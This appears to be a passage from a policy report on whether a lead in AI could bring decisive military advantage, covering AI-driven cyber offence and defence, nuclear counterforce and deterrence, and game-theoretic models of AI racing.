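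In OpenAI's tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The rating gives OpenAI some publicity, but it also obliged the company to delay parts of Astra's development and restrict its most advanced cyber functions, so OpenAI had reasons not to exaggerate. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports less dramatic results from an outside test, which used real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra did clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it failed most of the medium and hard challenges and solved none in the top category.

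### How real networks differ

The simulated networks were easier targets than a well-run government network. The Last Ones had no defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff to notice an intruder and cut it off. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant them to break into first, although they still had no passwords.

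AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Those safeguards would be an obstacle for criminals, but hardly for a government with its own copy of the model.

Other differences mean the tests underestimate what the models can do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Zero Energy was small and tidy, whereas real organisations have forgotten machines, old software and employees who open malicious attachments. The model could also do better with a larger budget or a human expert guiding it.

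Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises on cyber defence, takes a middle position. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he also thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some British companies' networks on their own. That seems a fair reading of the tests, but it leaves open how AI would do against the networks that matter most in a war, which usually have the best defenders.

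### Repairing software before the enemy finds the flaws

A state that gets the best model first can use it to find and repair flaws in its own software. The best-documented example is the Firefox browser, whose maker, Mozilla, fixed 22 security flaws found with Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Mythos Preview then found 271 more, all fixed in one release in April. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, calls that "an extraordinary number".

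Mozilla classed 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the high-severity flaws. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Firefox had 423 security fixes from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. One of the flaws AI found was 20 years old.

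An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to break in through Firefox, even if one is high-severity, because the browser keeps each website in a sealed-off process. In Mozilla's logs, the model repeatedly tried one way out of that process and failed because of an earlier change to Firefox's design.

Mozilla concludes that defenders can now win. Attackers need only one flaw, but they lose that advantage if AI lets defenders find and remove nearly all flaws cheaply, since "the defects are finite". The argument is persuasive for finished software, but programmers keep adding code, and Mozilla concedes that AI-written programs could become too complicated for people to understand.

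Defenders must also repair the flaws they find. More than 100 people contributed code to the Firefox effort, and Mozilla can send updates to its users over the internet. A water company may have to shut down a pumping station to update its control system, and the system's manufacturer may no longer exist. The NCSC now advises organisations to repair flaws within hours, which few operators of such equipment could manage.

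Some public bodies have started using AI for cyber defence. AISI spent two weeks using several models to look for mistakes in the setup of its own cloud systems, and found and fixed several real ones.

### The months when only one side has the model

The leader's opportunity comes when it has repaired its own systems but its rival has not. Suppose the rival gets an equally good model *L* months later, and that the leader and the rival need *a* and *b* months respectively to repair their systems once they have the model. The opportunity then lasts

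*L* + *b* − *a*

months. If both repair at the same speed, it equals the lag, which is about seven months for China. If the leader needs three months and the rival needs a year, it lasts 16 months.

A leading state that is slow to secure its own systems can also be vulnerable. If its power companies need two years to fix their security flaws, a rival seven months behind in AI will have 17 months to attack them. A state that leads in AI but has old infrastructure may therefore gain less from its lead than a better-organised state would.

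The calculation treats the flaws as a fixed set. A better model will find flaws that the last one missed, so each new generation opens another period of this kind. Shared software is a further complication. When an American company publishes a patch for a program used in both countries, Chinese users can install it too, and Chinese hackers can study it to learn what the flaw was. If the American government keeps the flaw secret, it can attack Chinese computers but leaves American ones exposed. It makes such choices through a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Programs that only China uses, such as its domestic operating systems, are better targets because keeping their flaws secret doesn't leave American computers exposed.

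Anthropic first gave access to Mythos Preview to selected partners, including defenders like Mozilla, and OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders. Anthropic says that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. It also quotes a Chinese analyst who felt that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. The image is close to Amodei's, but the analyst was describing a lead of months, which has not disabled China's computers.

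Open-weight models let everyone else catch up too. AISI found in 2025 that these models were six to ten months behind the best models in cyber ability, and it has more recently put the gap at four to six months. Haigh expects open models with abilities like Astra's in 2027. Open models are also cheap to run. *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, from The Decoder, reports that a long test on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. How well the leader repairs its own systems will therefore matter even if it never fights China.

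RAND uses exercises to examine how the American government should respond to surprises of this sort. Its 2026 exercise Cyber Surprise is part of a series called Day After AGI. Participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security, and must recommend a response to an acute crisis caused by advanced AI. In a real crisis over cyber weapons, such a committee might not know whether the rival was already inside American networks. Disconnecting a power company as a precaution could cause some of the disruption an attacker would want, and retaliating could start a war over an intrusion that was only espionage.

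### What Stuxnet and the war in Ukraine achieved

Getting into a network has rarely been enough to change what another government does. The best-known attempt is Stuxnet, a program that most specialists believe the United States and Israel wrote. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz by changing their speed while showing operators normal readings. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant's controllers, reportedly tested the program on similar centrifuges, and had to get it into a plant that was not connected to the internet.

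Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. It soon replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Some American officials thought the programme had lost 18 months to two years, though other specialists doubted the delay was that long. Stuxnet also spread to some 100,000 computers, most of which it was not meant to damage. Security companies discovered it in 2010 and published how it worked, which made the same attack very hard to repeat.

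Russia's cyber attacks on Ukraine's power grid had similar limits. In December 2015, after months of preparation, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within six hours. Another attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

About an hour before the invasion of 24 February 2022, Russia disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian armed forces used. The attack also interrupted remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The Ukrainians had other means of communication, and the first terminals for the Starlink satellite network arrived within days. In April 2022 Ukrainian defenders stopped an attack on the power grid that could have left about two million people without electricity. In December 2023 hackers put Kyivstar, a mobile operator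 with 24 million subscribers, out of service for several days. They had been in its network for at least seven months. Russian missile strikes, by comparison, had disabled almost half of Ukraine's energy system by November 2022, according to the country's prime minister.

Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist, explains these disappointments with what he calls the "subversive trilemma". Hackers want to act quickly, do a lot of damage and keep control of the effects, but improving one of these usually makes another worse. The Kyivstar attack did a lot of damage but took months. NotPetya, which Russia released in Ukraine in 2017, spread by itself and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide, some of it to Russian companies.

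Ukraine is an imperfect test. It had years of practice against Russian hackers and much help from Western companies, and Russia may have spared some networks because it expected to use them within days. A less experienced country might have suffered more.

### If skilled hackers were no longer scarce

Michael Sulmeyer, who used to be in charge of cyber policy at the Pentagon, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) that a shortage of experts is the main reason cyber operations have not had strategic effects, and that AI will ease that shortage. If he is right, Stuxnet and cyber operations in Ukraine are a poor guide to what a state could do with millions of skilled AI hackers.

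Numbers would help most with the problem that effects are temporary. If attackers disable *n* sites a day and each takes *t* days to restore, then on average

*n* × *t*

sites are out of action at any time. At the six-hour repair time of 2015, keeping 100 substations switched off would take 400 successful attacks a day. No human force could plan so many when each needed months of work. Thousands of copies of a model might, if they could prepare an attack in the 15 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra needed for Zero Energy. They could also attack telephones, banks and railways at the same time, so that repair crews could not call each other or reach the substations.

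AI would also ease Maschmeyer's trilemma, because a model that prepares an attack in hours can be both fast and careful. But it can't study equipment it has no access to, and damaging a turbine is a different task from breaking into an office network. A flaw it found last week may also be gone. Defenders with slightly older AI could close many flaws, disconnect important machines and operate them by hand. They would also learn more about the attacker's methods from each attack.

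Threatening a cyber attack is harder than carrying one out, because proving the threat is real shows the victim which flaw to repair. A very large AI lead could partly solve this problem, since the attacker could reveal one flaw and still have hundreds.

The most plausible use of a cyber lead is therefore to cause confusion for hours or days at the start of a war. China might use it to slow American help to Taiwan, or the United States might use it to blind Chinese air defences before a strike. Either would be a large advantage, but the side with better AI would still need ships, aircraft and soldiers to exploit the confusion. A nuclear-armed state without electricity or telephones could also still retaliate, unless the attack had disabled the systems that command its nuclear forces.

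## Whether AI could remove the threat of nuclear retaliation

Nuclear deterrence discourages an attack by threatening an unbearable nuclear response. It protects a weaker state only if some of its nuclear weapons would survive the enemy's first strike. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after such a strike a second-strike capability. They call an attack on the weapons themselves counterforce, and one that destroyed every weapon a "splendid first strike".

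The claim that an AI lead could give one state decisive superiority depends on whether that state could prevent nuclear retaliation. Marines fighting medieval swordsmen would face no threat to their home country, but a state three years behind in AI, with its army beaten and its power grid down, could still destroy New York or Shanghai if it had a few warheads left and could deliver them. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) therefore argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Aschenbrenner accepts this condition and thinks superintelligence would meet it.

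In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the Stanford political scientist James Fearon argues that the threat of nuclear retaliation can let a weaker state win a conflict if it cares more about the outcome. He compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war.

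His example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy. The United States and South Korea together are about 1,000 times as rich, ten times the gap that counts as extreme in Sytsma's economic model, yet they can't make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. Those weapons are only part of the reason, since North Korea can also bombard Seoul with conventional missiles.

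### How nuclear forces survive

Governments harden their nuclear weapons, hide them, or build too many for an enemy to destroy. Silos, reinforced underground tubes for long-range missiles, can withstand anything but a very close nuclear explosion, but everyone knows where they are. Submarines stay submerged for months. Large trucks called mobile launchers carry missiles between hiding places, and bombers can take off when an attack seems likely.

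Russia and China have all four. The United States has no mobile launchers, because the public would not accept nuclear missiles on its roads. Britain relies entirely on submarines and always keeps at least one at sea.

The surviving forces also need orders. The American command system has more than 150 components, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground, too deep for a direct nuclear hit to destroy.

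Governments also plan for the death of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter with the prime minister's instructions in case the country is destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* explains that, by most accounts, it would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond.

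### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a state has *n* weapons and an attacker destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. On average *n* × (1 − *p*) weapons survive, and the chance that none survives is

*p*^*n*.

With 100 weapons and a *p* of 0.99, one weapon survives on average. The chance that none survives is about 37 per cent, and the chance that two or more survive is about 26 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 100, the attacker needs a *p* of about 0.9995, or one failure in roughly 2,000 attempts. Doubling the number of weapons squares the chance of destroying them all, which at a *p* of 0.99 falls from 37 per cent to 13 per cent.

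Real weapons don't survive independently of one another, since a submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, all of which are lost if it sinks. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of sinking each of five submarines has a 95 per cent chance of sinking all five, but a single surviving submarine could still destroy a country's main cities.

The loss of command could disable every weapon at once. Let *c* be the chance that the attacker silences the whole command system for long enough to destroy whatever is left. The chance of no retaliation is then

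*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*^*n*.

For the 100 weapons above, a *c* of 0.5 raises the chance from 37 to 68 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent requires a *c* of about 0.92. An attacker that could reliably cut off command would therefore need much less skill at finding weapons.

The attack could also fail because the AI misses every launcher for the same reason. Suppose an AI system finds all 100 launchers 99 times in 100, but finds none the other time because the defender has learned how to fool it. One weapon still survives on average, and the chance that none survives is now 99 per cent, but if the attack fails, all 100 survive. An attacker that relied on one AI model for everything would be taking this kind of risk, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes.

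### Lieber and Press on accuracy and sensors

In "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known case that counterforce was becoming easier. According to their summary of the article in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017, mainly because of more accurate submarine navigation and better missile guidance.

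At the 1985 rate, an attacker would have needed 49 of these warheads to have a 99 per cent chance of destroying one silo, whereas two are now enough. Against 200 silos, one warhead each would leave about 20 silos intact, and two each would leave about two. With three each, there would be an 18 per cent chance that at least one silo survived. Again, these figures hold only if warheads fail independently, but one warhead's explosion can destroy another arriving just behind it.

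Lieber and Press also argue that better sensors are making it harder to hide. In 1991 the Coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can pass what they find to commanders much faster. Cuts in nuclear arsenals since the Cold War have also left fewer targets.

A 2018 reply in an American Physical Society newsletter accepts that greater accuracy makes silos more vulnerable, but says specialists had known this for decades. It also says that only the United States and Russia kept a significant share of their weapons in silos, and that greater accuracy does little against submarines, mobile launchers and bombers. China has since built more than 300 silos, so accuracy matters more than it did. But destroying a silo stops its missile only if the missile is still inside, and a country that detects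 an attack may launch its missiles before they are hit.

Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas argue in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press give no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines are vulnerable. This is a serious gap in a general theory of counterforce. It matters less to whether an American AI lead could remove the threat of retaliation, because that depends on whether the United States could find Russian and Chinese submarines.

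Lieber and Press expect that the strongest countries will be able to keep their nuclear forces safe, but that weaker ones with small arsenals will struggle to. On their account, a large American AI lead would endanger North Korea's deterrent well before Russia's.

### Tracking submarines

In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, concluded that nuclear deterrence would probably survive advances in AI. They later explained their reasoning on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Submarines would be the hardest nuclear forces for an attacker to destroy. The attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Low-frequency sound travels far but gets distorted and mixed with other noise. Submarines can be so quiet that some have collided with each other underwater.

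AI could help find missile submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for a submarine's wake. It could also direct fleets of underwater drones. But most such drones can't stay out for long or communicate far without giving themselves away. A rival could also sabotage sensors near its coast, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick's judgement that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for retaliation for at least 20 years.

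*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case on the other side. Pimpale imagines large constellations of satellites, some using radar and others scanning the sea with lasers. Lasers of some frequencies can detect submarines down to 200 metres, which includes normal operating depths, but only in clear weather.

Weather is a big problem for an attack that must find every submarine at the same time. If clouds independently hid each of five submarines half the time, the attacker could see all five at once only 3 per cent of the time. Pimpale recognises that satellites would give only occasional sightings and says underwater drones would have to follow the submarines continuously. Nobody has shown that drones can do this across an ocean.

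The Cold War gives both sides some support. According to Lieber and Press, the United States at times trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine. Winter-Levy explains that Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. Even then, the United States could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, which had many other weapons. Russian and Chinese submarines now generally stay nearer home, where their own forces can protect them.

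### Finding mobile launchers

Mobile launchers are probably more exposed to AI than submarines are. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so photographs for training an image-recognition system are easy to obtain. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) concluded that advanced technology was giving the United States and others a growing ability to attack mobile nuclear forces.

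Finding a launcher once isn't enough, because it may drive away before a weapon arrives. If it travels at speed *v* and nobody has seen it for a time *t*, it could be anywhere within an area of up to

π × (*v* × *t*)².

An hour after it is detected, a target moving at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of nearly 7,900 square kilometres. After ten minutes, the area is only about 220 square kilometres, so faster analysis greatly reduces the search area. In most unclassified models, the attacker then bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads, so a smaller area also requires fewer warheads.

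The same formula helps the defender, since driving twice as fast quadruples the area to be searched. Thomas MacDonald, whose work Lalwani describes, suggests hanging nets over roads and building decoys that look and behave like launchers. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites overhead. A crew could choose its next hiding place by tossing a coin, and Fearon points out that no AI could predict the result.

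Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises the view of RAND's Edward Geist that AI may help deception more than detection. Geist also argues that even a superintelligent computer may be unable to combine the sensor data needed for a splendid first strike. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

### Missile defence

A missile defence would make the first strike easier because it could stop some of the surviving weapons. If the strike destroyed 99 per cent of weapons and the defence stopped 95 per cent of the rest, each of the original weapons would have a 1-in-2,000 chance of getting through, which could meet the standard needed against 100 weapons.

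Stopping 95 per cent of a large salvo is far harder than stopping one missile. The defence has less than 30 minutes to track objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and tell warheads from decoys. Lalwani thinks American defences would probably work against a single long-range missile but do much worse against a barrage. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

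Pimpale thinks that AI could make large defences affordable by the mid-2030s. His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of adding a weapon with the cost of stopping it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender must spend far more than the attacker. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival, without such AI, still spends $1 million per missile, the advantage shifts to the defender. The leading state could then put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

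Pimpale bases the lower costs on the financial accounts of two American rocket companies. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and sales and administration take 21 to 22 per cent. Even if AI did all of that work for free, production costs, which make up the remaining 31 to 51 per cent, would limit the saving to a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would require AI to cut production costs by about 70 to 80 per cent as well. Pimpale points out that some parts are expensive mainly because of engineering and testing. For example, a device that measures a satellite's orientation can cost $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. That makes large savings plausible for some components, but he doesn't show them for whole weapons.

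Decoys could also cancel the saving. If a missile releases nine decoys alongside its warhead, a defender that can't tell them apart has to shoot at all ten objects, which costs $1 million even at $100,000 a shot. AI might learn to recognise decoys, but it would have to do so by observing the rival's missile tests, and the rival could make those tests misleading.

A perfect missile defence would not stop bombs that arrive another way. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo intended to cross oceans by itself. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's territory in advance. In 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields.

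### Cutting off command

AI could help an attacker find mobile command posts or disrupt warning satellites. Cyberattacks are harder to assess because governments keep the details of their nuclear networks secret. AI models can now take over well-protected simulated networks, but nuclear command systems are probably among the best-defended networks. They use several kinds of software and several radio frequencies, and some parts aren't digital at all.

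Fearon recommends isolating these systems more strictly from other networks and using printed tables of random codes. Isolation isn't perfect, as Stuxnet demonstrated. But he adds that the effect of a cyber attack on command systems would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications returned. Winter-Levy likewise thinks such an attack could give the attacker time to carry out the rest of a first strike.

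Arrangements such as Perimeter and the British letters make this plan dangerous. The attacker would have to know what the other side's forces would do if they lost contact, and losing contact might itself lead them to launch.

### Countermeasures and the time they take

A state that doubts its deterrent can build more weapons. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) forecast that China would roughly double its deliverable warheads within a few years, from about 350 to 700, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 700 independently placed weapons, seven would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all of them would be less than one in 1,000.

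Quieter submarines and better decoys also don't require AI as good as the leader's. Pimpale answers that a leader with much cheaper production could outbuild the defender. That would be a problem for a defender relying on new silos, which are costly and easy to see. It's less clear that outbuilding the defender would overcome measures such as netting and decisions made by coin toss.

Timing may matter more than cost. Winter-Levy describes a "window of vulnerability" that opens when AI progress produces a military advantage faster than the threatened state adapts. Building thousands of satellites or interceptors would take years, and rivals would see it happening. Software that found launchers in images the United States already had could appear suddenly and remain secret. A seven-month lead could open such a window if detection software were the only thing the attacker lacked, but Lieber,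 Press, Pimpale and Winter-Levy all describe attacks that need much more than software.

### Why an attacker could hardly be sure

A government can test parts of a disarming strike by firing missiles at empty silos, or by following foreign submarines and checking its predictions when the submarines return to port. But it can't rehearse destroying another country's whole arsenal at once. It also can't test malicious software on that country's real command network, because the other side might mistake the test for the start of an attack.

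Engineers need 59 successes in a row to show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system works at least 95 per cent of the time. The planners of a first strike would have no full trials and would depend on simulations, which are only as good as their information about the target. AI could build better simulations, but Fearon doubts that it could reliably estimate the chance of success when thousands of uncertain steps all have to work.

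Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system produced locations for all of China's nuclear weapons and labeled them certain. Even a president who trusted those locations would have to order the launch of hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons to destroy China's arsenal. During its atomic monopoly, the United States declined to start a preventive war against the Soviet Union, which couldn't retaliate with atomic bombs.

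Pimpale thinks future leaders may be less reluctant to strike, because accurate low-yield warheads could keep deaths in the tens of thousands. That estimate is more believable for remote silos than for ports and command centres near cities. Keeping deaths that low also requires knowing exactly where the mobile launchers are, because bombarding large areas with nuclear warheads would kill many more people.

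### What an imperfect strike would be worth

Many academics think a strike that left 10 per cent of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons intact would be pointless, because those weapons could still devastate the United States. But American policy has long been based on damage limitation, the idea that losing two cities is much better than losing 20. On this view, even a partial counterforce capability could make American threats more believable and discourage an enemy from starting a war.

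The damage-limitation argument matters because AI would improve counterforce long before it made possible a splendid first strike, which would leave the enemy unable to retaliate. But even if retaliation destroyed only two American cities, it would be one of the worst disasters in the country's history, and few political aims are worth that risk. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic school of thought that holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of retaliation is enough.

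Even if a first strike had a 90 per cent chance of success, the attacker would probably hold back because it would face a one-in-ten chance of losing cities. But the defender would see a nine-in-ten chance of being disarmed if it waited too long, so in a crisis it might disperse its launchers, let junior commanders fire without orders, or decide to launch on warning, before any enemy warhead had landed. Its rival could mistake these precautions for preparations to attack.

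Launch on warning protects silos but makes false alarms much more dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in one hour out of 1,000. If the chance of a real attack in a given hour is also one in 1,000, an alarm is genuine only about half the time. Leaders who put that chance at one in 100 would conclude from the same alarm that an attack was about 91 per cent likely. Fear of a rival's AI could therefore lead them to trust a false alarm by raising their estimate of the chance of attack.

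*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states that trust their second-strike forces are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. A state that fears a sudden attack might automate its early warning to save time. The software would have to learn from simulated attacks because there have been almost no real ones, and officers might trust it more than Stanislav Petrov trusted the Soviet warning computer in 1983. The United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, which rules out the most extreme form of automation but doesn't give leaders more time to decide.

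### The conditions for failure

For a large nuclear power's deterrent to fail, an attacker would have to be able to destroy nearly all its weapons at once, or stop the surviving weapons from launching or reaching their targets. The defender would also have to miss the danger or respond too slowly.

| Condition | Published evidence so far |
| --- | --- |
| Destroying silos whose missiles haven't launched | Close to being met, though not demonstrated in war |
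| Finding all mobile launchers at once | Better sensors and AI help, but nobody has shown it against decoys and a well-prepared defender |
| Tracking and sinking all submarines at sea at once | Not shown to be near |
| Blocking command until the other weapons are gone | Unknown, because the networks are secret |
| Stopping nearly all surviving warheads | Plausible against a very small attack, but not against Russia or China |
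| Gaining these abilities before the rival adapts | Possible if AI progress became very fast, but not at today's pace |

A small nuclear power with few hiding places and no reliable submarines could lose its deterrent much more easily. AI could plausibly put North Korea's deterrent at risk without coming close to disarming Russia or China. Conquering either of those countries would require several of the harder conditions to hold at once, and a leader willing to risk losing major cities if they didn't.

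## Why states race: game theory and the value of coming first

Nobody has shown that an AI lead would let one state disarm and dominate a large nuclear power, but a government may race if it merely suspects that it would and that a rival might get the lead first. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps explain how such beliefs can produce a race that both sides would prefer to avoid.

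### Two states and two levels of risk

Suppose two equally capable states can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth 10 to each state, losing −10 and mutual restraint 4. A disaster, such as losing control of the AI, is worth −50 to both. If only one state races, it wins unless there is a disaster. If both race and there is no disaster, each wins half the time, so the race is worth 0 to each on average.

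The table shows what a state can expect at two levels of risk. At the lower level, the chance of disaster is 5 per cent when one state races and 10 per cent when both do. At the higher level, the chances are 20 and 30 per cent.

| What happens | Lower risk | Higher risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 |
| It holds back alone | −0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = −12 | −0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −18 |
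| Both race | 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 50 = −5 | 0.7 × 0 − 0.3 × 50 = −15 |

At the lower risk, a state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (7 against 4) or races (−5 against −12). Both states therefore race and get −5, although each would get 4 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which states race even though they expect racing to harm them, because coming second would be worse. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs.

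That conclusion no longer follows at the higher risk, because a state that expects its rival to hold back now prefers to hold back too (4 against −2). A state that expects its rival to race still prefers to race (−15 against −18). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone. This is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma. An agreement can help even if it changes no payoffs, as long as it changes what each state expects the other to do.

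Holding back can be the better choice even when the rival is more likely to race than to hold back. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*q* − 18(1 − *q*) and racing is worth −2*q* − 15(1 − *q*), so holding back is better if *q* is above one third.

If the risk from a mutual race were 40 per cent instead of 30, joining the race would be worth −20, and a state would hold back even if its rival raced. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same three possibilities in a much richer model. Two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and the danger depends on how far the best AI is ahead of that knowledge. Racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they study when the danger is low, restraint is the only one when it is high, and either can occur in between. They write about firms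 but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Governments may race even if the prize isn't real, because they act on what they believe a lead is worth. Suppose a lead in fact brings only ordinary benefits, so that winning is worth 5 and losing is worth 3. At the lower level of risk, racing alone would then be worth 2.25, holding back alone 0.35 and a mutual race −1.4. Holding back would be best whatever the rival did. But two governments that believe winning is worth 10 and losing is worth −10 will still race, and will accept a 10 per cent risk of disaster to do so. If CNAS is right that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, governments could be making this mistake now.

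If only one government believed that coming first would bring decisive superiority, it would race alone as long as the other was sure of its own view. But if the other saw its rival spending enormous sums, it might start to wonder what the rival knew.

### Trading safety for speed

States choose both whether to race and how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the classic model of the second choice. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s*. When *μ* is large, capability matters more to winning than taking fewer precautions does.

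The model also includes hostility, *e*. At 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI. At 1, another team's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety slightly improves its chance of winning but makes the AI more dangerous if it would have won anyway. These effects balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*. More teams and more hostility both reduce safety.

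When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader looks at its lead over the team in second place, Δ, and chooses

*s* = Δ / *e*,

again up to a maximum of 1. At that level it isn't worth the second team's while to take the extra risk needed to overtake. With full hostility and a lead of 0.2, the leader accepts an 80 per cent chance of disaster. It can afford complete safety only if its lead is at least as large as the boost it would get from abandoning all precautions. This is a formal version of the argument that a large American lead would leave time for caution.

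The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| Teams | Hostility | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row of the table, disaster is more likely when teams know more, because a leader that sees a rival just behind it can tell whether cutting corners would change the result, while a team that knows nothing can't. But when both skill and hostility matter little, open information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams makes disaster less likely, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

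Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. They find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can build a lead in secret before its rival responds. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and can use information only to judge how close the race is, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can also respond when a rival speeds up.

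A government would therefore like its rival to see that it has slowed down, but perhaps not how close behind it is, and the same inspection may reveal both. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume as Mueller's chapter, thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty about who has what, and that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in another chapter that speed is itself the problem, because it makes companies and countries cut corners.

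Under the restraint Fudenberg and Koh describe, only the leader ever waits. It stops some distance beyond what is safe until either safety research or its rival catches up. American officials would dislike this policy because it would give away much of the lead that the United States wants to keep. Amodei, by contrast, proposes slowing down without losing ground to China.

### The RAND models

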